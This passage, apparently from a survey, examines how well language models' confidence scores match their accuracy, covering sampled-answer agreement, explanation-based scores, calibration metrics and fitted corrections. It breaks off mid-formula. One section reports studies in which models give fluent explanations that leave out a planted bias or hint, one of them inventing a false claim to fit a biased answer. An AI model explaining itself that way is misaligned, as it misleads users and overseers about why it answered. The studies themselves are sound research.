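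*CALIBER* (2026) has a model state its confidence both before and after it reasons, because it has different information at each point. Before reasoning, the model can only estimate how likely it is to solve the question, so the training target is based on a group of attempts. If three of eight attempts succeed, a suitable target is 0.375. After reasoning, the target is whether that answer is right. The paper reports better calibration on mathematics and question answering with little loss of accuracy.

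These training methods improve a model's stated confidence, but they don't require its samples to become more varied. A model that states a confidence of 0.6 may still give the same answer every time. As these methods spread, stated confidence could become more reliable while agreement among a model's answers stays too high.

### Whether reasoning models are better calibrated

*When Calibration Rankings Reverse* reports that, in earlier studies, models trained to reason at length were often better calibrated than other models on tasks that need reasoning, but results on factual questions were less consistent.

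In *Read Your Own Mind*, Podolak and Verma (2025) varied how much a single model reasoned before answering. They tested a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, which had learned to reason from the outputs of DeepSeek R1, on 270 questions about facts and mathematics. When the model tried to stop early, they added the word "Wait" to make it continue. Without reasoning, its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.56, barely better than chance. With 100 to 500 tokens of reasoning, AUROC rose to about 0.80 and accuracy rose from 41% to 63%.

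Part of that gain might reflect better answers, but on factual questions the ranking improved even though accuracy stayed level. Reasoning apparently helped the model judge its answers there without helping it get more of them right. The model was still overconfident, stating an average confidence of about 95% for right answers and 80% for wrong ones. Its overall average confidence was about 89%, 26 points above its accuracy of 63%.

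Other scores get worse with reasoning. Welch and colleagues found that reasoning tended to make answer probabilities worse at ranking answers, and in one of Althoubi's models a higher answer probability became a sign of error. These results are compatible with the gain in stated confidence, because a model that has considered two answers can take that doubt into account when it states its confidence, even if its reasoning has settled on one.

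Training also affects how readily a reasoning model admits ignorance. In OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA*, the early reasoning models o1-mini and o1-preview declined to answer more often than GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. OpenAI suggests that they may use their reasoning to recognize what they don't know. But among later reasoning models, o4-mini declined only 1% of questions on the same benchmark, while gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52%. The ability to reason at length can't by itself explain such a wide range.

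Together, the studies suggest that reasoning often makes a model's stated confidence more informative, but it doesn't remove overconfidence in wrong answers, and it can make other signals of confidence worse.

### Explanations that omit the cause of the answer

An explanation can also conceal what led a model to a wrong answer. Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* by planting biases in prompts. In one version, they gave the model several worked multiple-choice examples, with the options reordered so that the right answer was always A. In another, the user suggested an answer. In both, the bias pointed to a wrong option on the new question the model had to answer.

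The biases reduced the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 by as much as 36 percentage points on 13 reasoning tasks. Of 426 explanations that supported a biased answer, only one mentioned the bias. In one example, the model had to judge whether a sentence about the footballer Wayne Rooney shooting from "outside the eighteen" was plausible. Without the bias, it connected the phrase with the 18-yard box and judged the sentence plausible. When biased towards answer A, "implausible", it claimed that the phrase came from another sport.

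Newer reasoning models seem to reveal such influences more often, but they still leave out many of them. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, planted hints in multiple-choice questions. When the models switched to the hinted answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, used different cues and found that R1 described their influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model not trained to reason at length.

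Planted hints are artificial, and ordinary prompts may contain fewer biases. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for the problem without planting hints. They asked models pairs of questions, such as whether place A is south of place B and whether B is south of A. Models sometimes answered yes to both and gave a coherent argument each time. Something other than the stated argument, perhaps a preference for "yes", must have influenced at least one of the answers.

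Repeated sampling doesn't average out such a bias. If $b$ is a feature of the prompt that influences the answer, every sample comes from

$$p(a \mid q, b) = \sum_e p(e \mid q, b)\; p(a \mid q, e, b)$$

The sum covers different explanations, but $b$ stays the same. Suppose the model chooses a wrong option 95% of the time when the user suggests it and 30% of the time otherwise. Five samples would then all choose that option 77% of the time with the suggestion in the prompt, but only 0.2% of the time without it. Each sample may include a fluent explanation that never mentions the suggestion. Changing the prompt can expose the bias, as Ding did for GPT-4.1 mini by shuffling the options.

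### Hidden and summarized reasoning

Users of some commercial models can't compare the original reasoning. OpenAI has withheld its models' full reasoning since o1 in 2024 and offers model-written summaries. Anthropic began returning summarized reasoning with its Claude 4 models in 2025.

Summaries can distort chain agreement. They may make two samples look alike by leaving out the steps that differ, or make samples with the same steps look different by selecting different ones from each. A summary may also omit a mistaken step that decided the answer.

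A user can instead ask for an explanation in the visible response, but the model may have already chosen its answer in the hidden reasoning. The explanation is then written after the answer is chosen, even if it appears first on the screen. Becker and Soatto's score worked less well with explanations written after the answer, so results from models with visible reasoning may not apply to models with hidden reasoning. Access to the full reasoning would help, but the hint experiments show that even this text can omit what influenced the answer.

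### Which errors sampled explanations could reveal

Whether explanation sampling detects an error depends largely on the cause.

| Cause of the wrong answer | Likely pattern across samples | Could comparing explanations help? |
|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge and a fresh guess each time | Different answers and reasons | Yes, but counting answers would usually be enough |
| A falsehood common in the training text | The same answer, often with the same familiar reason | Rarely |
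| Training that concentrates on the best guess | The same answer, perhaps with varied reasons | Possibly |
| A bias in the prompt that the explanation omits | The same answer, with reasons made up to fit | Only if the reasons conflict or are visibly false |

In the third case, where a model has learned to commit to its best guess, explanations have the best chance of adding information to a count of answers. The model may have no settled reason for its guess, so it may give a different one each time. But sound answers can also have several explanations, so variation alone wouldn't distinguish them from guesses.

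In the fourth case, judging each explanation separately could work better than comparing them. The explanation falsely claims that Rooney's phrase belonged to another sport, and a model might detect the error if it were given the explanation without the biased examples. The entailment check in the stable explanations method could then give that explanation a low score. However, this would lower the confidence only if another sample had a better explanation for a different answer.

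When a wrong answer comes from a learned falsehood, the model that checks the explanation has probably learned it too. Still, Becker and Soatto's score generally ranked GPT-4-turbo's correct answers to TruthfulQA above its wrong ones, so the model's outputs must have contained some usable sign of uncertainty about many of its errors. The result is based on few errors, and it doesn't show how many of them the model would have repeated in every sample.

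Researchers could adapt Turpin and colleagues' design to test whether an explanation score separates right answers from wrong ones when all of a model's samples agree. They would suggest an answer to each question, right for half the questions and wrong for the other half, and keep only the questions on which every sample follows the suggestion.

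## Whether consistent explanations give calibrated probabilities

A stability score may differ from the probability that an answer is correct. Answer agreement is calculated from the model's answers without checking whether they are right, so an agreement of 0.8 need not mean 80% accuracy. The same applies to the stable explanations score, which averages the model's own probabilities, and to chain agreement, whose scale depends on how the software compares steps.

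Agreement would be calibrated if the model's probabilities for whole answers already matched its accuracy and the user drew enough samples at temperature 1. With only five samples, it would be too high even if those probabilities matched, because the method scores whichever answer is most common. Suppose a model gives each of two answers with probability 0.5. The more common one gets three, four or five of the five samples, and its share averages 0.69. With 40 samples, the average share is still 0.56. Scoring an answer that the model gave separately from these samples avoids this bias.

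### The right order but the wrong numbers

Suppose a model answers 100 questions five times each, and the confidence score for the most common answer to each question is the share of the five answers that match it.

| Answer agreement | Questions | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 60 | 48 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 25 | 14 | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| 0.6 | 15 | 5 | 0.33 | 0.27 |

Accuracy rises with agreement, so the groups are in the right order. But the scores average 0.89 and the model is right on only 67 questions. The calibration error is

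$$\text{ECE} = 0.60 \times 0.20 + 0.25 \times 0.24 + 0.15 \times 0.27 = 0.22$$

Relabelling the groups 0.80, 0.56 and 0.33 reduces the ECE on these questions to 0 and the Brier score from 0.24 to 0.19. A constant score of 0.67 for every answer would have a Brier score of 0.22, which is better than raw agreement but worse than relabelled agreement. AUROC stays at 0.70 because relabelling doesn't change the order of the answers.

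After relabelling, all 60 unanimous answers score 0.80, including the 12 wrong ones. The user can therefore expect about 12 errors but can't tell which answers are wrong. Ranking the 60 answers would require another signal, perhaps one from the explanations.

The ECE won't stay at 0 on new questions either. The accuracies of 0.80, 0.56 and 0.33 are estimates from small groups, and so are the accuracies on the next 100 questions. Even if those questions came from the same source, chance alone would produce an ECE of about 0.08.

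### How temperature changes the score

Agreement also depends on the sampling temperature, which is unrelated to what the model knows. Suppose a model chooses between two one-token answers and gives the first a probability of 0.60 at temperature 1, or odds of 1.5 to 1. Halving the temperature squares those odds, and doubling it takes their square root.

| Temperature | Odds | Probability of the first answer | Chance that all five samples choose it |
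|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.25 to 1 | 0.69 | 16% |
| 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 0.60 | 8% |
| 2 | 1.22 to 1 | 0.55 | 5% |

The model's parameters are the same in every row, so at most one of the three probabilities can match how often the model is right on questions like this one. *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) notes that a model at temperature 0 is almost perfectly consistent for trivial reasons. With perfect consistency, every answer would score 1, and the ECE would equal the model's error rate.

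When the model explains before it answers, temperature acts on every token of the explanation, so this simple formula no longer gives the answer's probability, but raising the temperature still lowers agreement. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) drew ten forecasts for each of 296 questions at each of ten temperatures, using an eight-billion-parameter model trained to forecast events. Average agreement fell from 66% at temperature 0.2 to 30% at temperature 2.0, while accuracy stayed near 37% up to about 1.6. At the lowest temperature, agreement therefore overestimated accuracy by almost 30 percentage points.

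Finding the temperature at which average agreement equals accuracy requires questions with known answers. Changing the temperature can also change the answers. *Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation* (2025) found that, as temperature rises, single samples become less accurate while a majority vote over many samples becomes more accurate, often peaking at a temperature near 1.0. The best temperature for voting may differ from the one at which average agreement equals accuracy.

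Models also differ in how temperature affects their consistency. *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) measured how much accuracy varied between repeated runs. Accuracy stayed steady even at temperature 1.0 for two models trained to follow instructions, but varied more as the temperature rose for a third model, OLMoE-7B.

### Calibration of the stable explanations method

Becker and Soatto's method did not improve calibration. The table shows ECE with their standard prompt.

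| Question set | GPT-3.5, answer agreement | GPT-3.5, stable explanations | GPT-4, answer agreement | GPT-4, stable explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 0.109 | 0.123 | 0.194 | 0.117 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.152 | 0.210 | 0.076 | 0.077 |
| MedQA | 0.157 | 0.169 | 0.112 | 0.158 |
| MMLU law | 0.207 | 0.259 | 0.233 | 0.262 |
| MMLU physics | 0.127 | 0.186 | 0.069 | 0.083 |
| Average | 0.150 | 0.189 | 0.137 | 0.139 |

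On GPT-3.5, answer agreement was better calibrated than the explanation-stability method on all five question sets, with or without a chain-of-thought prompt. Adding that prompt lowered the method's average expected calibration error (ECE) slightly, to 0.176. On GPT-4, every method tested, including plain token probability and stated confidence, had an average ECE between 0.137 and 0.144. These differences are too small to be meaningful with 100 questions per set.

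Weighting by entailment didn't help calibration either. On the four sets other than law, GPT-3.5's average ECE was 0.172 with the weights and 0.163 without them. The weights are relative within each question, so they don't indicate how often the model is right in general.

Becker and Soatto argue that expected calibration error (ECE) is the wrong test. Calibration measures assume that the questions used for training, calibration and testing all come from the same distribution, and nobody can confirm or refute that assumption when a new question arrives. They want to measure doubt about the answer, but in their view ECE mixes it with doubt about whether new questions resemble old ones, which no score can measure. They add that ECE has a bias that depends on the model's accuracy and the choice of bins.

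The point about new questions doesn't explain the results in the table, though it is a sound warning about the future. Nobody had fitted these scores to earlier questions. ECE compared the scores with outcomes on the test questions themselves, and on GPT-3.5 the two differed by 0.19 on average. AUROC, the measure that favours their method, comes from the same questions and could also change on new ones. Anyone who acts on a probability needs it to match outcomes. If a clinic accepts every answer scored above 0.95 without a check, it needs to know whether 5% or 20% of those answers are wrong.

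Becker and Soatto's complaint about bins has more support. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) describes ECE with fixed bins as potentially quite biased. It relies mainly on the Brier score and a similar measure, log loss, partly because a constant score equal to the model's accuracy gets a perfect ECE. The number of bins may matter less than Becker and Soatto fear, though. In *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026) recomputed ECE with 10, 20 and 30 bins on school mathematics problems, and it barely changed. For Llama-3.1-8B's answer probabilities on GSM8K, ECE was 0.166, 0.167 and 0.167.

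### Three ways to turn a count into a confidence score

*Calibrating Large Language Models with Sample Consistency*, by Lyu, Shridhar and colleagues (AAAI 2025), is the most direct study of whether consistency gives calibrated confidence. They tested eleven models on nine sets of reasoning questions, covering mathematics, questions that combine several facts, planning, and family relationships. For each question they drew 40 samples at temperature 0.4, took the most common answer, and computed three measures of confidence in it.

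Let $p_1, p_2, \dots$ be the shares of samples that end in each distinct answer, from most to least common, and let $k$ be the number of distinct answers. The three measures are

$$\text{Agreement} = p_1, \qquad \text{Entropy-based} = 1 + \frac{1}{\log k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i \log p_i, \qquad \text{FSD} = p_1 - p_2$$

First-second distance (FSD) is the fraction of samples that give the most common answer minus the fraction that give the second most common. Like entropy, it depends on how the minority answers are split. If three of five samples agree, FSD is 0.2 when the other two give the same answer and 0.4 when they differ.

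In the planet example, where four of the five sampled answers are Jupiter and one is Mercury, agreement is 0.80, FSD is 0.60 and the entropy-based score is 0.28. All three scores come from the same answers and range from 0 to 1, but they can't all be the probability that Jupiter is correct.

The table gives average Brier scores for nine of the eleven models. For the three OpenAI models at the top, the last column gives the best score among several alternative methods, such as stated confidence. For the others, it gives the score for the likelihood of the generated text, the only alternative tested.

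| Model | Agreement | Entropy-based | FSD | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.119 | 0.116 | 0.114 | 0.154 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.221 | 0.205 | 0.207 | 0.271 |
| Codex | 0.151 | 0.175 | 0.159 | 0.179 |
| LLaMA 70B | 0.154 | 0.182 | 0.165 | 0.252 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.183 | 0.205 | 0.191 | 0.324 |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | 0.216 | 0.220 | 0.215 | 0.384 |
| Olmo 7B | 0.202 | 0.240 | 0.223 | 0.514 |
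| Olmo 7B, instruction-tuned | 0.239 | 0.250 | 0.246 | 0.478 |
| Olmo 7B, instruction-tuned, then DPO | 0.268 | 0.253 | 0.259 | 0.523 |

All three consistency measures had better Brier scores than the alternatives on every model, but they did not always beat a constant score of 0.5 for every answer, which has a Brier score of 0.25. All three were worse than this on the last Olmo model, and text likelihood was worse on every open model.

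Agreement worked best for Codex and most of the open models, while GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 did slightly better with the other two measures. Lyu and colleagues suspect that training on human preferences explains the difference. That would make sense if such training makes agreement too high, since FSD can never exceed agreement. In the example of 100 questions, replacing agreement with FSD would lower the ECE from 0.22 to about 0.15. But unanimous answers would still score 1, as they do under all three measures, and estimating how often they are wrong requires information beyond the counts.

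### Explaining first and instruction tuning

Lyu and colleagues also compared a prompt that asks only for the answer with four that ask for reasoning first, in the form of ordinary steps, smaller questions, computer code, or smaller questions combined with code. Reasoning significantly improved Brier scores for all three OpenAI models, the two larger LLaMA models and both Mistral models. The smallest LLaMA model and the Olmo models didn't show this pattern. Smaller questions combined with code worked best for the OpenAI models, and ordinary steps worked best for most of the others.

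Some of this improvement may come from higher accuracy rather than better calibration. Explaining first also made the models more accurate, and higher accuracy can lower the Brier score even if confidence matches outcomes no better than before. For example, a constant confidence score equal to the model's accuracy has a Brier score of 0.25 when accuracy is 50% and 0.16 when it is 80%. Higher accuracy may also explain part of why larger LLaMA models had better scores.

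Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, had the opposite effect. When agreement was the confidence measure, the Brier score rose from 0.183 to 0.216 for Mistral and from 0.202 to 0.239 for Olmo. Training Olmo further with DPO raised its score to 0.268. This result fits the evidence that later training concentrates probability on fewer answers, but it comes from two pairs of small models, and only Olmo had the DPO stage. The researchers advise applying their recommendations with care.

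### Better results on mathematics than on facts

Agreement among a newer model's samples can come close to a calibrated probability on some tasks. In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026) tested nine reasoning models with up to 14 billion parameters. All nine answered two sets of mathematics problems, and six also answered three sets of science and trivia questions. For each question, the researchers scored one answer by the share of 100 further samples that agreed with it.

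| Score | ECE, mathematics | ECE, other questions | AUROC, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with 100 samples | 0.037 | 0.144 | 0.836 |
| Average token probability | 0.102 | 0.293 | 0.655 |
| Stated confidence | 0.135 | 0.401 | 0.635 |
| Classifier fitted on labelled answers | 0.038 | 0.064 | 0.732 |

On mathematics, raw agreement was as well calibrated as a classifier trained on answers marked right or wrong. On the other questions, its error was more than twice the classifier's. The gap may exist because a model can learn falsehoods and repeat them every time, although Zollo and colleagues didn't test this. They state that agreement "is not a correctness probability" and use it because it usually tracks correctness.

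They then use agreement to correct other scores without any labels. For each of several hundred questions, the model answers twice, and the method records whether the two answers match. A curve fitted to these matches converts a score such as token probability into the expected rate of agreement. The average ECE of token probability fell from 0.197 to 0.069. (The samples' temperature, at 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9, made no significant difference to the results.)

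Such a correction can only be as good as agreement itself. If $C$ is the corrected confidence, $S$ the true rate of agreement and $Z$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, then

$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}[Z \mid C] - C\,\big| \;\le\; \big|\,\mathbb{E}[S \mid C] - C\,\big| + \big|\,\mathbb{E}[Z - S \mid C]\,\big|$$

Comparing more pairs of answers brings the confidence estimate closer to the model's rate of agreement, but it does not bring that rate closer to the model's accuracy. If a model never changes its answer to any of 60 questions and is right on 48, its agreement is 1 and its accuracy is 0.80, a gap of 0.20 that can be measured only with labelled answers.

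### Fitting a correction on labelled questions

Alves and Vermeersch corrected a score by fitting a curve to labelled answers, and there are several ways to do this. Relabelling the three groups in the example is the simplest, called histogram binning. Isotonic regression fits a series of steps that never go down as the score rises. Platt scaling fits a smooth curve with two parameters:

$$r' = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a z + b)}}, \qquad z = \log\frac{r}{1-r}$$

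Here $r$ is the original score, and the user fits $a$ and $b$ to the labels. Some versions use another measure of the score for $z$. Temperature scaling is the special case in which $b$ is 0 and $a$ is $1/T$. Despite its name, it changes the finished score and does not affect sampling.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) calls temperature scaling the simplest and most effective such method for classifiers in general, but it works poorly on agreement scores. At $T = 2$, a score of 0.9 becomes 0.75, but no positive $T$ can move a score from above 0.5 to below it. A unanimous answer has infinite $z$, so its score stays at 1 for any $T$. Platt scaling has the same problem with unanimous answers unless the user first caps the score below 1 or uses $r$ itself in place of $z$.

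*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) fitted four corrections to a small Llama model's stated confidence, using half of its answers to a set of factual questions, and tested them on the other half. ECE fell from 0.568 to 0.302 with temperature scaling, 0.147 with histogram binning, 0.075 with isotonic regression and 0.008 with Platt scaling. On exam questions, where ECE started at 0.176, temperature scaling did best, at 0.021, and histogram binning made calibration worse. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) found temperature scaling generally ineffective for code revision, while the other three corrections performed about equally well.

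The number of labels needed depends on the precision required. Ma and colleagues found that 50 labelled questions were often enough to improve ECE substantially. They corrected token probabilities, but the same methods work on any score, including one based on explanations. Harder question sets needed fewer labels, because a random sample of easy questions contains few errors to learn from. If a model is right 94% of the time, 50 questions will include about three mistakes.

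Estimating an accuracy of about 0.80 to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 250 labelled answers from the unanimous group. If 60% of questions get unanimous answers, that means labelling about 410 questions.

Fitting a correction could also change how the stable explanations method compares with answer agreement. On GPT-4, the stable explanations score ranked answers better than answer agreement on average, and a fitted correction would keep most of that advantage while reducing the calibration error. Becker and Soatto didn't try this, which is consistent with their distrust of calibrating on earlier data.

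### What happens when the questions change

According to *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026), a fitted correction should stay reliable on new questions from the same distribution. Ma and colleagues found that it can fail badly on different questions when they moved corrections between GSM8K and a harder variant, GSMHard. The table shows the expected calibration error (ECE) of Llama-3.1-8B's answer probabilities after correction with isotonic regression.

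| Questions scored | Model's accuracy | No correction | Correction from the same set | Correction from the other set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 82% | 0.166 | 0.056 | 0.355 |
| GSMHard | 35% | 0.622 | 0.064 | 0.413 |

The correction from the easier set helped on the harder one but didn't lower the scores enough. The correction from the harder set more than doubled the error on the easier one, because the scores there were only slightly too high and it lowered them too much. Applying one model's correction to another could be even worse. A correction fitted to a Qwen model's answers on GSM8K gave Llama an ECE of 0.624 on the same questions.

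Zollo and colleagues found a similar pattern with their label-free corrections. On mathematics, their corrected token probabilities had an ECE of 0.045 when the fitting and test questions came from the same set. When the questions came from different sets, ECE was 0.140, worse than the 0.101 without correction. On the science and trivia questions, a correction fitted on a different set still reduced ECE from 0.290 to 0.180.

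*Unanimously Wrong* provides the best evidence on whether answer agreement itself gives calibrated probabilities, using medical questions. Unanimous answers were right 87% of the time on MedQA but only 21% of the time on expert-level questions, so a confidence score of 0.87 based on the MedQA results would be far too high for the expert-level questions.

A correction stays accurate if only the mix of agreement scores changes, but not if accuracy at a given score changes. Suppose the next 100 questions in the earlier example include only 20 unanimous ones, 30 with an agreement of 0.8 and 50 with an agreement of 0.6. If the accuracy within each group stays the same, the model's overall accuracy drops from 67% to about 50%, but the corrected probabilities of 0.80, 0.56 and 0.33 remain right. If unanimous answers are now right only 60% of the time, the 0.80 is wrong. A user can see the mix of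 scores change without knowing which answers are right, but can't see accuracy change within a group. Becker and Soatto's objection holds only for this second kind of change, and the practical response is to keep checking some new answers.

### When a ranking is enough

Many uses don't need a probability. If an editor has time to check 40 of the 100 answers in the example, she should choose the 40 with the lowest agreement, which contain 21 of the 33 errors. Changing the scores without changing their order wouldn't affect her choice. Lyu and colleagues ran a similar test with GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. They replaced the least confident answers with correct ones, replacing as many answers as the model had got wrong. Accuracy rose most when they used consistency to choose the answers. AUROC is the right measure for such uses, although Podolak and Verma label it "calibration quality" in one of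 their tables.

Keeping the error rate of accepted answers within a fixed limit requires a ranking of answers by confidence and enough labelled answers to choose the cut-off. A calibrated probability is needed when a person reads the number, when a program chooses between answers from two models that score confidence on different scales, or when the right action depends on the size of the risk.

Under the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues propose, a right answer might earn one point and a wrong one lose three, so answering raises the expected score only when confidence is above 0.75. With raw agreement, the model in the example would answer the 85 questions that score 0.8 or more, getting 62 right and 23 wrong for a total of −7 points. With the relabelled scores, it would answer only the 60 unanimous questions, getting 48 right and 12 wrong for a total of 12 points.

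## Whether repeated sampling is needed

An agreement score, corrected or not, requires the model to answer every question several times. This takes little compute when an explanation is a paragraph long, but a model trained to reason may write thousands of tokens before it answers, and it must do so again for each extra sample. Some researchers therefore look for signs of uncertainty within a single explanation. Proponents of sampling reply that many users can't see the signals these methods use, and that counting answers requires no training.

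### What five samples cost

Suppose a model writes five explanations of five steps each. The table shows how much work is needed for answer agreement, for the stable explanations method, and for step matching between every pair of explanations.

| Method | Explanations written | Short calls to the model | Runs of an entailment classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer agreement | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Stable explanations | 5 | 10 | 0 |
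| Step matching, all pairs | 5 | 0 | 500 |

The 500 runs come from ten pairs of explanations, with 25 pairs of steps in each and two directions of entailment. Comparing only one original explanation with the other four, in the style of Tanneru and colleagues, reduces this to 200. The classifier is small, but the number of runs grows with the square of the number of steps per explanation. With 50 steps, comparing all ten pairs of explanations takes 50,000 runs.

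When explanations are long, most of the computing time goes into writing them. Five samples of 5,000 tokens come to 25,000 tokens, but the user needed 5,000 of those anyway to get an answer. The ten extra calls of the stable explanations method make the model read another 50,000 tokens but write only about ten. Reading is faster than writing because the model can process a given text all at once instead of token by token. A user with enough hardware can also draw the five samples in parallel, so sampling raises the price more than it lengthens the wait.

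### How scores change with the number of samples

Becker and Soatto tested their method on GPT-3.5-turbo with one, three and five explanations per question. On simple questions such as those in CommonsenseQA, the ranking of answers improved little after the first few explanations. On the medical and legal questions, it improved steadily up to five, the largest number they tried, so more explanations might have helped. Calibration error fell gradually on all five question sets.

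With a single explanation, the entailment weight cancels out because the method divides it by itself, so the score is the probability of the answer given that explanation. If this score has variance $\sigma^2$ across explanations, averaging it over $N$ independent explanations reduces the variance to $\sigma^2/N$. If every explanation of an easy question leads to nearly the same probability, $\sigma^2$ is small and averaging removes little noise.

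By the same arithmetic, extra samples bring diminishing returns when measuring answer agreement. Suppose a model gives its answer to one question in 90% of samples and its answer to another in 60%. One further sample of each ranks the two correctly 65% of the time, counting a tie as half. This rises to 79% with three samples, 86% with five and 95% with ten. Going from five samples to ten removes nearly two thirds of the remaining mistakes but requires twice as much sampling.

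### Resampling from points within an explanation

Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Forking Fast*, use many more samples to find out which part of an explanation settles the answer. They fix one explanation, written with greedy decoding, and stop at each token. For every possible next token $w$ with a probability of at least 5%, the model writes $S$ new endings at temperature 1.0. The distribution of final answers at position $t$ is then

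$$o_t(a) = \sum_w \tilde p_w\; o_t^{(w)}(a)$$

where $\tilde p_w$ is the weight of token $w$ and $o_t^{(w)}(a)$ is the share of its endings that give answer $a$. In the planet example, Mercury's share might stay near 20% until the explanation mentions the 88 days, then jump to 95%. The researchers call such a place a forking point.

The experiment used two models with eight billion parameters and 100 multiple-choice exam questions. The version of DeepSeek R1, which writes longer explanations, was resampled at each sentence instead of each token. With 200 endings per branch, the experiment used 1.77 billion tokens.

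To reduce the amount of sampling needed, they built a statistical model that smooths the estimates. With hundreds of endings per position, the answer distribution was nearly flat between forking points, and most of the variation in smaller samples was noise that shrank in proportion to $1/\sqrt{S}$, where $S$ is the number of endings per position. Their model therefore finds the abrupt changes and pools the counts from neighbouring positions between them. With five endings at every fourth token, smoothing was equivalent to drawing five times as many endings. With 30 endings it was equivalent to drawing 3.3 times as many, and with 100 it made no difference. At the largest forks, where at least a fifth of the probability moved at once, the smoothed estimates were slightly worse than the raw counts.

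Even the reduced version generates far more tokens than ordinary sampling. For a 200-token explanation, sampling five endings at every fourth token produces at least 250 endings of about 100 tokens each, or 25,000 tokens, while five complete samples take 1,000. At the first token, the method estimates nearly the same answer distribution as those five samples. It also locates the decisive step, which a person could then check. Bigelow and colleagues compared smoothed estimates with raw ones and measured distance from the model's own answer distribution, so their results don't show whether forks predict wrong answers.

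### Signs of doubt along one explanation

*Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* predicts correctness without drawing more samples. It computes three kinds of uncertainty at each token. The simplest two are the entropy of the next-token distribution and $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the token the model chose. The third uses gradients to measure how sensitive $p$ is to small changes in the model's parameters. It also computes all three for the eventual answer, which requires extra passes through the model at every step.

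Five numbers summarize each of the six curves: the average near the start, in the middle and near the end, the slope, and how well a straight line fits. A simple classifier then learns to predict from these 30 numbers whether the answer is right. In correct explanations, uncertainty tended to fall more steeply and less evenly.

The table shows AUROC for this profile and for Self-Certainty, a score based on how far each token distribution is from uniform. ProntoQA consists of small logic problems with unusual words.

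| Model | GSM8K, profile | GSM8K, Self-Certainty | ProntoQA, profile | ProntoQA, Self-Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | 0.783 | 0.491 | 0.799 | 0.566 |
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion) | 0.758 | 0.566 | 0.550 | 0.549 |
| Qwen 2.5 (0.5 billion) | 0.807 | 0.689 | 0.519 | 0.565 |
| DeepSeek R1 version (1.5 billion) | 0.786 | 0.703 | 0.672 | 0.615 |
| Qwen3 (0.6 billion) | 0.727 | 0.728 | 0.657 | 0.611 |

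The profile works fairly well for all five models on school mathematics. On logic, it works well for one model and hardly better than chance for two. The parts that need the most computation seem to contribute little, since most of the predictive power came from the uncertainty of the next token, and a classifier using a single simple measure reached an AUROC of 0.78.

The first 300 tokens of an explanation were enough for an AUROC of up to 0.801 on GSM8K. A system could therefore abandon a doubtful explanation early and start another, as the paper suggests. But solutions to these problems are often only a few hundred tokens long, so for some models 300 tokens may be most of the explanation.

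*ChainUQ* first estimates from the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B how likely the conclusion of a single explanation is to be right. A second model, a Mistral model with 24 billion parameters, judges whether each intermediate claim has support, follows from earlier claims and helps to justify the conclusion. The final score mixes an estimate from the hidden states alone with one that also uses evidence about the reasoning:

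$$\tilde s = \alpha_b\, s_{\text{both}} + (1-\alpha_b)\, s_{\text{states}}$$

The weight $\alpha_b$ differs between ranges of scores, and a fitted curve then corrects the result.

The hidden-state estimator was trained on HotpotQA, where its AUROC was 0.759, compared with 0.749 for the best competing method. On three datasets it wasn't trained on, it scored 0.751 (StrategyQA), 0.658 (bAbI, a set of simple reasoning exercises) and 0.625 (MuSiQue, which requires combining several facts). It scored higher than the competing methods on all three, though by only 0.001 on MuSiQue.

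The evidence about the reasoning seems to help more. On HotpotQA, an isotonic correction of the first estimate gave an ECE of 0.020 and a Brier score of 0.157, while using the evidence lowered these to 0.011 and 0.049. A constant score would get a Brier score of about 0.19, so 0.049 is remarkably low. One reason for caution is that the Mistral judge also decided which answers counted as correct. If it approved a bad step and the wrong conclusion that followed, the evidence would agree with the label even though both were wrong.

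ChainUQ's main results include no method based on repeated sampling. SelfCheckGPT ranked HotpotQA answers somewhat better in Wang and Zhang's benchmark, but it used five samples from other models in a different set-up. Using a large judge on a single explanation also takes substantial computation. Computation per token grows roughly with a model's size, so the judge uses about as much to read one explanation as the eight-billion-parameter model would use on three. A test at equal computation would let the smaller model draw about four samples.

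### Counting tokens on which two models disagree

In *Probability Is Not Enough*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) count the points in an explanation where two models would have continued very differently. They started from an earlier method that multiplies the probabilities of tokens related to the answer. When they replaced those probabilities with a constant, calibration generally improved, which suggested that the number of selected tokens mattered more than their probabilities.

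Their own method has two models read the same finished explanation. At each token, it compares the models' next-token distributions $P$ and $Q$ with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$\text{JSD}(P,Q) = H\!\left(\tfrac{P+Q}{2}\right) - \tfrac12 H(P) - \tfrac12 H(Q)$$

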